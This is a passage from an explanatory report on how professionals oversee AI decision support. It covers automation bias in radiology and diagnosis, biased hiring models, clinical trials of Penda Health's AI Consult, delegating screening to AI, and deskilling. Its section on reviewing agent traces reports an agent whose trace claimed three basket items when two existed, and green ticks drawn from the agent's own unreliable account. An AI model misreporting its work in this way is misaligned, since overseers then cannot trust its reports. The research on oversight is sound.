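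The comparison is harsh because it counts every departure from the right category as an error. The categories are grades, and some of the roughly 18% to 20% of right suggestions that radiologists changed may have been reasonable disagreements about a borderline image. Still, if the very experienced radiologists corrected wrong suggestions and changed right ones at the same rates while using a system that was wrong only 5% of the time, they would correct 23 errors in every 1,000 readings and replace 168 right suggestions with wrong ones.

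More experienced radiologists did better when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of those mammograms right. The inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that put a mammogram in too high a category. In a screening clinic, that error could mean calling healthy women back for more tests.

A system can also mislead by failing to flag something. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers detected a median of 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI. These are omission errors like those Skitka's students made, and they suggest that readers take an unmarked image as a sign that nothing is there.

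Sánchez also cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI system or to a human expert. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a more general difficulty with judging advice.

### Advice that doctors could ignore

The radiologists in Dratsch's study saw a suggestion with every image, but a doctor with a chatbot can choose not to consult it. Training might also help the doctor recognise a bad answer. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested physicians who had both the choice and the training.

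Between June and August 2025, researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what language models can do, how to question them and how to evaluate their answers. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary references. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

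Physicians who received the unchanged recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received the altered ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20). The physicians' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the unchanged recommendations and 76.1% with the altered ones.

Those averages include the three cases in which both groups had unaltered advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the whole gap comes from the altered cases, and the second group's leading diagnosis was right in roughly 54% to 62% of them, depending on whether one uses the adjusted gap. That range is close to the 60% catch rate in the example above, but it probably overstates how well the physicians spotted bad advice, because some of them never saw it. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for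 doctors, reports that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT.

The trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead physicians after 20 hours of training. It cannot show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken the course. It also had no group working without AI, so we don't know how many of the altered cases the physicians would have got wrong by themselves. This makes any catch rate harder to interpret, because a doctor who gives the same wrong answer as the AI may have followed it or made the same mistake independently.

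### An assistant that listens to the consultation

One way to separate the two is to run the AI in every consultation but show its suggestions in only some. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) did this with 13 family physicians from Madrid's public health service. Each physician held 20 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model, with cases drawn from a pool of 40 deliberately difficult ones.

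An assistant made by Medsys AI listened to the conversation. In 140 consultations, it showed the physician a changing list of possible diagnoses, along with questions to ask and examinations to consider. It resembles the platform in the third clinic more than a chatbot does, because its suggestions could influence the interview while it was still under way. In the other 120 consultations, the assistant produced diagnoses in the background without showing the physician anything.

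Physicians could submit up to three diagnoses. At least one was right in 75% of consultations with visible assistance and 65% of those without. After adjustment for differences between physicians and cases, the gain was 12.3 percentage points (confidence interval about 3 to 23). The gain for physicians' first diagnosis was smaller and could be due to chance.

The hidden suggestions reveal how often physicians would have agreed with the assistant anyway.

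| | Suggestion hidden | Suggestion shown |
|---|---|---|
| Physician agreed with a right suggestion | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| Physician agreed with a wrong suggestion | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |

When the assistant was wrong, physicians who had not seen its diagnosis gave the same wrong one 40% of the time. Measuring only the 57% rate with the assistant would overstate how many errors it caused, because physicians were likely to make many of them without it. The difference of about 16 points suggests overreliance (following the platform when it is wrong), but it is inconclusive (P = 0.09; adjusted confidence interval, −3 to 37 points).

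Seeing a right suggestion raised agreement by 18 points, about as much as seeing a wrong one. If that pattern is real, physicians were not very good at telling when to follow the assistant, and they benefited, as in Everett's trial, because it was right more often than wrong.

Rejecting a wrong suggestion is also easier than correcting it. Physicians did not follow the assistant in 22 of the 51 consultations where they saw a wrong suggestion, but they did not necessarily find the right diagnosis in all 22. Their first diagnosis was right in 79 of the 140 assisted consultations. If 73 of those were consultations where they agreed with a right suggestion, they found the right diagnosis in only six of the 51 where the suggestion was wrong, a catch rate of about 12%. The same subtraction gives 14 of 47, or 30%, for physicians who could not see the suggestion. These are rough estimates from small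 numbers, on cases chosen because they were hard.

The assistant seemed to help most on the hardest cases. On the easiest quarter of cases, physicians did about 8 points worse with it than without it, perhaps because a long list of possibilities distracts someone who already knows the answer. Cusacovich and colleagues treat this pattern as a hypothesis because they defined difficulty by how physicians had done without the assistant.

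There are also reasons to be cautious about the benefit. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI. Physicians in the comparison group had no guidelines, search engine or colleague to consult, which might have closed some of the gap. The assistant also ran on GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, which are now old models, so its error rate is a poor guide to that of current ones. How people respond to wrong suggestions may change more slowly than the models do.

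### Decisions with no single right answer

Hiring and lending decisions are harder to check than diagnoses, which a later scan or blood test may show to be wrong. The platform's proposal can be unfair even if the chosen applicant does well. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) studied this problem for the European Commission in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

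The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants did as many sums as they could in five minutes, to represent job performance. They also received money and chose how much to return, to represent repaying a loan. The researchers then trained models to predict both results. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score, while a "generic" version also used gender and nationality. The generic version strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

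Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals from the two countries chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair version and a third had the generic one. The researchers told participants whether their AI took gender and nationality into account, and the screen showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade. Participants earned more if the applicants they chose performed well.

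The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they had tended to favour women and Germans. With the discriminatory AI, their choices shifted against women and Italians. With the fair AI, the gender difference disappeared, but they still favoured Germans.

Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, participants chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow software's advice. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either version of the AI, so judged by their pay, they showed considerable underreliance (rejecting the platform when it is right). The Commission's short account of the study, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction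 on discrimination* (2025), mentions that participants relied equally on both versions but not how low that reliance was, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the professionals did whatever the software proposed.

The two findings are compatible. An AI that changes only a few choices in a hundred can still alter who gets hired across a large company if those changes always favor the same group. A reviewer looking at one pair of applicants would have trouble catching this, because choosing a particular man over a particular woman may be reasonable. The discrimination is visible only across many decisions, so a catch rate for single proposals does not measure it.

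The experiment also shows that the catch rate depends on what counts as a mistake. A banker who followed the generic AI made a profitable choice, but possibly a wrong one by the standard of equal treatment. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals said they saw their role as representing their employer, and they were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on how their decisions had turned out.

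### Checking an agent's trail

Reviewing an AI agent's work can mean checking dozens of steps as well as the final answer. Agents usually produce a trace, a record of what they did and why, often with screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), by researchers mostly based at Microsoft, reports three studies of how well people find errors in these traces. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm, and used Magentic-UI, an experimental agent that operates a web browser.

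In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and read the trace. Many finished tasks were still wrong: one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

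The trace could be misleading. One participant read in the trace that the agent had added three items to the basket and believed this, although the browser showed only two. Another noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to "just trust it".

The second study tested three shorter ways of presenting the trace, which the researchers prepared by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A written summary linked its claims to screenshots. A specification listed what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed, such as that the family would bring no guests. Participants recognized wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the summary and 65% with the specification. Each format came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's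 process had seemed reasonable, and a flowchart mainly shows the process, which can look sensible even when a step was badly executed.

For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the specification. It marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked the requirement to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the old one. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

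| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the first two rows are inferred from the published averages. With the new interface, participants found errors about 40 seconds faster but found no more of them, and they were more confident when they missed one. The green ticks may have contributed, because the researchers marked each requirement according to the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the participant saw a tick.

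Participants also only had to say whether an answer was right. The first study suggests that finding the right answer would have been harder, so the 54% is an upper limit on the catch rate as defined above. However, many participants checked answers by doing the task themselves in the browser, which is thorough but removes much of the reason for having an agent.

Half the answers in the third study were wrong, so review was bound to look useful. If the agent were wrong only 5% of the time and people still recognised 54% of its errors, review would reduce total errors only if they rejected fewer than about 2.9% of its right answers. Two rejections in 24 is 8%, well above that limit. Even with no rejections, 24 answers are too few to show that the true rate is below it. When something never happens in *n* independent trials, a common rule puts the highest plausible rate at about 3/*n*, which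 is 12.5% here. Researchers would need more than 100 right answers without a rejection to be reasonably confident that the rate was below 2.9%.

### From experiments to practice

A hospital or bank could not apply the catch rates from these experiments to its own reviewers. To observe enough mistakes, researchers make the AI wrong far more often than most organisations would accept. The suggestions were wrong in 30% of Dratsch's test cases and half of those in Qazi's altered set. Qazi's team again put errors into three of six cases in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), a later trial with ChatGPT-5.1. With an error rate of 5%, a physician would have to work through 60 cases, on average, to see three wrong recommendations, which would take more than twelve hours at the pace of Qazi's trial.

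Catch rates could be lower in practice than in experiments, because a reviewer who may see a hundred good proposals before a bad one has less reason to check carefully. They could also be higher, because mistakes in practice have consequences. A radiologist who misreads a test image harms nobody and may not look as hard as usual. A doctor with a real patient can also order another test, ask a colleague or see the patient again next week, and any of these may reveal a mistake that the first review missed. The experiments don't show which of these influences is stronger.

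Evidence from real clinics is thinner. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, looked for signs that physicians were copying the chatbot's assessments. A classifier did little better than chance at telling the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not. There were also no reliable differences between the groups in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show how often physicians caught the chatbot's mistakes. The notes would look as similar if the physicians had ignored the chatbot, or if its assessments usually matched what they would have written anyway. The result contrasts with the Chinese field experiment, in which patients' access to a chatbot did shift physicians' decisions.

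Error rates in real use can also be high. Sánchez argues that the mammography experiment had far more errors than clinical systems do, but the same review describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers compared its output with the records of 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw those alerts one patient at a time. They could dismiss a false alert, but they had no easy way to see how often the model was wrong overall or to count the patients it had never flagged.

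## Do professionals decide better with such platforms?

A doctor who misses half of a platform's mistakes may still decide better with it than alone, if most of its proposals are right and the doctor acts on them. Evidence of this from real consultations is scarce, and much of it comes from Penda Health, a network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Patients there usually see a clinical officer, a practitioner with a three-year diploma who treats conditions from colds to high blood pressure, often without a senior colleague to ask.

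### Software that checks the notes

Penda's platform, AI Consult, comments on the officer's work instead of proposing a plan at the start. In the version Penda introduced in early 2024, officers had to click a button to get AI feedback. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that officers used this version in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

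In January 2025, Penda rebuilt AI Consult to run in the background. Each time an officer fills in part of the electronic record (such as the complaint, the tests or the diagnosis) and moves on, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick and means the model found no problems. Yellow appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore. Red is for problems that could endanger the patient, and it opens a pop-up. The officer has to acknowledge the pop-up before continuing but can still leave the decision unchanged.

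Penda took several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It first ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Missing vital signs triggered a red alert from the start. So did gaps in the patient's history, but officers in a busy clinic could not realistically fill them all, so Penda relaxed that rule.

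NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a visit by a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. The tool displayed a yellow alert about his fast heart rate, with an instruction to check his heart. She heard a whoosh through the stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital heart defect.

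Njeri had more control over her workflow than the doctor who saw the breathless woman in the third clinic. She examined the patient and reached a diagnosis before the software gave any feedback, so the feedback could not anchor her initial judgment. But the software had only her notes. It could suggest a missing question or examination, but if she had not recorded the heart rate, the software could not have detected that it was fast.

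### Fewer errors on paper

Between January and April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits from this period. They asked 108 physicians to look for errors in a random sample of 5,666 records, without telling them which clinicians had used the software.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult (95% confidence interval) | Visits needed to prevent one error |
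|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% (22–41%) | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 10% (1–19%) | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7–24%) | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% (7–18%) | 14 |

These are relative reductions. They imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

The table covers only the period from March onwards. In February, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were much smaller and could have been due to chance. Officers with the software were leaving red alerts unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits. The comparison group's rate was similar, even though the software recorded that group's alerts without showing them to the officers.

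Penda then had managers and respected colleagues coach the officers and told each officer how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with everyone else's. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed near 40% in the other group. The study therefore measured the combined effect of the software, coaching and feedback. A hospital that only installs the software may get February's results.

Officers with AI Consult also began to trigger fewer alerts. The share of visits in which the model's first response to at least one part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45% to 50% in the comparison group. Korom and colleagues think the officers learned to avoid common mistakes. The officers may also have learned to write notes in a way that avoided alerts, since Penda was ranking them by those alerts.

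The physicians' ratings give some reason to think the alerts tracked real quality. The physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits where the final diagnosis alert was red and 21% of those where it was green. They often disagreed with each other about whether a diagnosis was wrong, scoring 0.23 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Such disagreement would normally hide a difference between groups rather than create one. A stronger reason for caution is that OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

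### A trial that followed the patients

In a later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested whether patients did better too. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. They counted treatment as a failure if a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Six Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events without knowing which group the patient was in.

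Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which suggests fewer failures with the software, although the interval includes 1 (no difference).

The raw and adjusted results can point in opposite directions because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the comparison group, while Umoja 1 had 310 and 723. If patients at some clinics tend to do worse, the raw rates partly reflect which clinic people went to. The adjusted figure is the better guide, but its interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. NPR reported this same estimate as a "23% decrease in treatment failures",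 but the decrease may be due to chance.

The notes did improve. When the panel reviewed 2,000 records, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with AI Consult, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. Per patient, the model cost about four cents and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. The median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups.

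### How officers answered the red alerts

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the model's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Then it judged whether the officer's decision to follow the advice, or not to, was justified. Only one pairing of the trial's published counts fits its totals:

| Officer's response to the advice | Justified | Not justified |
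|---|---|---|
| Followed it fully | 180 | 15 |
| Followed it partly | 86 | 487 |
| Did not follow it | 18 | 214 |

The panel therefore considered 716 of the 1,000 decisions unjustified. In 701 of those cases, the officer had followed the software's advice only partly or not at all, so the main problem was underreliance. Some officers may have had good reasons that they did not write down, such as a patient refusing a test, and the panel could not have known these from the records.

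Officers using the 2024 version sometimes had the opposite problem and accepted harmful advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records and found actively harmful recommendations in 115. In 67 of these, the harmful advice appeared in the officer's final notes. It did not in the other 48, which would mean officers caught 42% in everyday practice. The true rate is probably lower, because officers left their notes unchanged in 62% of all visits and may have kept out some harmful advice only because they ignored all the advice. However, in 118 visits, risks in the officer's original notes had completely disappeared from the final version.

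Penda's own audit of 100 outputs from the 2024 version had found none unsafe. If 7.8% of outputs were harmful, as the physicians' review suggests, a random sample of 100 would contain no harmful outputs only about once in 3,000 tries. The two sets of reviewers probably judged harm by different standards.

### Why better decisions may not show in two weeks

Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the officer does, so there are few treatment failures to prevent. In the 2025 study, AI Consult prevented about 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits. If one in 20 of those errors would have led to a treatment failure within two weeks, preventing them would mean three or four fewer failures per 1,000 patients. Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a fall of ten per 1,000, from 2% to 1%. They estimated a fall of five per 1,000, with a range from 13 fewer failures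 to one more. One of them, Bilal Mateen, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

Many benefits also take longer than 14 days to appear. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a patient diagnosed with bacterial tonsillitis whose blood test also showed anaemia. AI Consult flagged the anaemia, and the officer added iron deficiency to the diagnoses. Treating the deficiency could make a large difference to the patient over several months without affecting whether the sore throat cleared up.

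A less favorable explanation is that the notes improved more than the care did. Officers could copy the model's suggestions into the record, making the note more complete without necessarily changing the patient's care. Consistent with this, officers with AI Consult were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly, diagnose high blood pressure or start treating it. But the comparisons of antibiotic use and of starting blood-pressure treatment each covered only about 300 patients, so they could easily have missed an improvement. The trial rules out a large short-term benefit, but not a small one, at these clinics, which already had regular audits and feedback.

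### When the AI does better alone

The Kenyan officers often did not use the good advice they had. Experiments have similarly found that professionals using an AI system did worse than the system alone. In an early trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez recounts, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, those with ordinary references scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh's team suggested that physicians wrote poor prompts, stuck to their first diagnosis or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial did not test these explanations.

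In a later trial by Goh and colleagues on treatment decisions, physicians scored higher with GPT-4 than without it, but took longer. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, the physicians using GPT-4 still did not outperform GPT-4 alone. Everett's trial had a similar result.

Newer systems still show a gap between what the AI achieves alone and what professionals achieve with it. *RareLens* (2026) describes an AI system for rare diseases that handled 21.3% of cases successfully from beginning to end. Physicians using it managed 10.0%, and physicians without it 0.8%. Physicians were therefore about twelve times as successful with the system as without it, but less than half as successful as the system alone. The paper also cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI were, on average, less accurate than the better of the two alone. This shortfall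 tended to be largest when the AI alone was more accurate than the people alone.

The break-even condition for review would predict this, because the better the AI gets, the more often a disagreement is the professional's mistake.

These experiments do not show that the AI could replace a consultation. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) points out that they isolate complex reasoning from the rest of clinical work, and that many of the participants had never used an advanced AI system. A written case also supplies facts that somebody in the clinic would have to ask for. If researchers turned the breathless woman's visit into a test case, they would include the flight and the sore calf, and the AI would probably suggest a clot.

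In routine practice, it is hard to tell whether the professional's judgement or the software's is better. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software that looks for clots in the lung. At first, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the software flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12%. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or stopped checking as carefully. The number of scans per radiologist each month nearly doubled, and patients' death rate did not change.

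When radiologists diagnosed a clot and the software did not, neither found one in 54% of the follow-up scans done within 30 days. Some of the first diagnoses were probably wrong. But treatment can dissolve a clot within a month, so the later scans do not prove that the software was right.

### Giving some cases to the AI

If human review adds little to some kinds of case, an organisation could let the AI decide those cases and save people's attention for the rest. Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, propose assigning each case to the AI alone, a clinician alone, or a clinician who sees the AI's answer. They list six criteria for choosing among these options.

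| Criterion | How it could affect the route |
|---|---|
| Type of task | The AI gets only the kinds of image and patient it was built for |
| Clinical context | A clinician takes the case if the patient's history makes the AI's answer unreliable |
| Seriousness of the decision | A possible cancer gets both the AI and a clinician |
| The AI's confidence | Cases with low confidence go to a clinician |
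| The AI's known weaknesses | A clinician takes the kinds of case it often gets wrong |
| People's known weaknesses | The AI assists where clinicians often make mistakes |

Earlier proposals relied mostly on the AI's confidence. Jia and colleagues argue that confidence is not enough, because some decisions are too serious to delegate even when it is high, and because neural networks are often too confident, including about cases unlike any in their training data.

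One example is COBIx, a program that examines biopsies of the large bowel. Between 30% and 40% of these samples are normal, and COBIx could report some of those without a pathologist. It would first send blurred slides and tissue from other parts of the gut to a person. Large-bowel biopsies make up about 10% of a laboratory's tissue samples, so even if COBIx handled every normal one alone, it would clear only 3% to 4% of the total.

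Jia and colleagues consider image-reading more suitable for delegation than intensive care, where a patient's condition can change quickly. The breathless woman's case would also be a poor candidate. A delegation rule can take account of clinical context only if somebody has collected it, and the platform could assign a very high probability to heart failure because its questionnaire had missed her sore calf.

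### How many people should read a mammogram?

Researchers have tested delegation most thoroughly in breast screening. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, although fewer than 1% of the women screened have cancer. An AI system can score each mammogram for risk and so determine how many radiologists read it.

The Swedish trial MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported breast screening or to standard double reading. In the AI group, one radiologist read scans that the AI scored from 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Córdoba, Spain, of a strategy in which no radiologist reads the low-risk scans. Each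 of the 31,301 women's scans went through both this strategy and ordinary double reading, so the researchers could see what the AI missed. In both trials, the radiologists who read scans also had the AI's help in spotting cancers.

| | Sweden | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists reading a lower-risk scan | One | None |
| Radiologists reading a high-risk scan | Two | Two |
| Change in reading workload | −44% | −64% |
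| Change in cancers found at screening | +29% | +15% |
| False alarms | No difference | More women recalled (5.5%, up from 4.8%) |

The Swedish workload and detection figures come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Finding more cancers at screening does not prove that the AI strategy misses fewer dangerous ones, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next appointment. Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial does not establish the 12% cut reported in AusDoc's headline. It did establish that the AI strategy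 was not worse by more than 20%, the margin the researchers had set in advance, while needing far less of radiologists' time.

OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the AI in the Spanish trial labelled 19,917 scans as low risk, and that ordinary double reading found cancers in 11 of those women. That is about 0.6 cancers per 1,000 scans, compared with 21 per 1,000 among the scans the AI sent to radiologists. The AI strategy found 54 cancers that double reading missed but failed to detect 24 others that double reading caught, a net gain of 30. It also recalled about 220 more women for further tests.

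Norwegian researchers estimated from past scans that a similar rule could reduce human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found, as Yao and Chae (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*.

England is testing the more cautious arrangement, in which a specialist still sees every scan. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* (November 2026) announces a three-year study of nearly 700,000 women, which will test whether one specialist, rather than two, can read most scans.

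### Objections to delegation

An AI system can be very accurate on average and still fail on an unusual kind of case. Jia and colleagues cite a prostate cancer program that performed poorly on several uncommon forms of the disease. If such a program decides cases alone, patients with those forms bear most of the risk. But people also do badly on rare cases. The physicians in the *RareLens* comparison solved almost none without help, and Huang and colleagues found that their AI agent improved doctors' accuracy most on rare diseases. This is a reason to give rare cases to a clinician and an AI together, but the delegation rule has to identify an unusual case before anyone has diagnosed it.

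Conditions can also change after a trial ends, for example if a clinic starts serving an older population, buys new scanners or updates the software. Nine of the 11 low-risk cancers in Córdoba were on tomosynthesis scans, which build a layered picture of the breast from several X-rays, though fewer than half the women had one. This small sample suggests that a screening service could raise its miss rate just by replacing its machines. Jia and colleagues recommend reviewing the delegation criteria whenever the AI system changes, but this would not catch a change in the patients or the equipment.

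Delegation also removes the people who might notice the AI's errors. The Spanish researchers know about the 11 missed cancers only because radiologists read those scans anyway, which nobody would do in routine use. Eleven misses over 22 months is one every two months. If the rate tripled, there would be three every two months among some 1,800 unread scans.

Having radiologists check a random sample works poorly for such rare errors. A 5% sample of the unread scans in Córdoba would be about 1,000 scans and would contain, on average, half a cancer. If the miss rate tripled, the average would still be below two, and about one sample in five would contain none. The radiologists would also have to spot the cancers, and most of those in the unread scans were subtle. A screening service could instead count interval cancers, which would cover misses from every scan, but those cancers can take two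 years or more to appear.

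## What does long use do to professional skill?

A radiologist who spots a wrong AI suggestion today probably learned to read mammograms without AI. If radiologists check the software's readings instead of making their own, they may lose that ability, and their successors may never develop it. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing about industrial plants where operators had gone from running a process to watching a computer run it.

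### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge argues that automation takes over the routine work that keeps people's skills up, but a person still has to step in when something unusual goes wrong. Emergencies take more skill than normal operation, so the operator is left with the hardest part of the job and loses the practice that would prepare them for it.

An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, whereas a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has only watched for a long time may perform like a beginner again, and may not be able to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction. Knowledge also fades, because people most easily recall what they use often. Operators also need to know what the process has been doing recently. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came in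 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it, but an operator who has to take over in an emergency can't do that.

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge thought that automated plants were relying on skills their operators had learned from earlier manual work, and that later generations would not have those skills. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may require the most spending on training.

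### When the software also makes the plan

The premise about routine work fits the third clinic's platform well, because the doctor there gets less practice at both choosing the next step and carrying it out.

Skill at choosing the next step may fade faster than skill at carrying it out. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites aviation research by Casner and colleagues, who found that automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to follow the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Bainbridge had expected both kinds of skill to decline. If the same is true of doctors as of Casner's pilots, the breathless woman's doctor will still be able to listen to a chest after years with the platform, but may be slower to think to ask about a flight.

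The premise about emergencies needs more revision. A plant has alarms that signal when the operator should take over, but the platform presents the woman's possible clot as an ordinary case of heart failure, so the doctor has to recognise that the case is unusual before intervening. The cases that the software gets wrong are also not always the ones that people handle best, since AI systems already do better than unaided physicians on many rare diseases. The doctor is more likely to have an advantage in noticing a fact that the software never collected, a skill doctors practise by taking histories.

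Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, followed 42 cancer-care staff for a year after their hospital system introduced software that drafts radiation treatment plans. Specialists called dosimetrists design these plans, which must give the tumour enough radiation while sparing the organs around it. Planning became 15% faster and the plans got slightly better. But one dosimetrist who used to draw up three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two after seeing the software's version. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists admitted they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand.

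The researchers then asked a couple of dosimetrists to make a plan without the software, and the dosimetrists took longer than they used to. The exercise was informal, and most of the other evidence is staff's accounts of themselves. Some of the change may also have been sensible, since staff checked routine plans less and unusual ones more, and one senior doctor ignored the software's plan when a patient's anatomy was odd. But Ehsan and colleagues observed that less experienced staff sometimes trusted the software even in complex cases.

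### The Polish colonoscopy study

Colonoscopy provides firmer data. Doctors use it to look for adenomas, which are growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the video during the examination. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

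Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the software switched on or off automatically depending on the day. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 unaided examinations from the three months after. The same 19 endoscopists did all of these examinations. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

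Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. They found as many advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, per examination as before, so any extra misses were probably among less dangerous growths.
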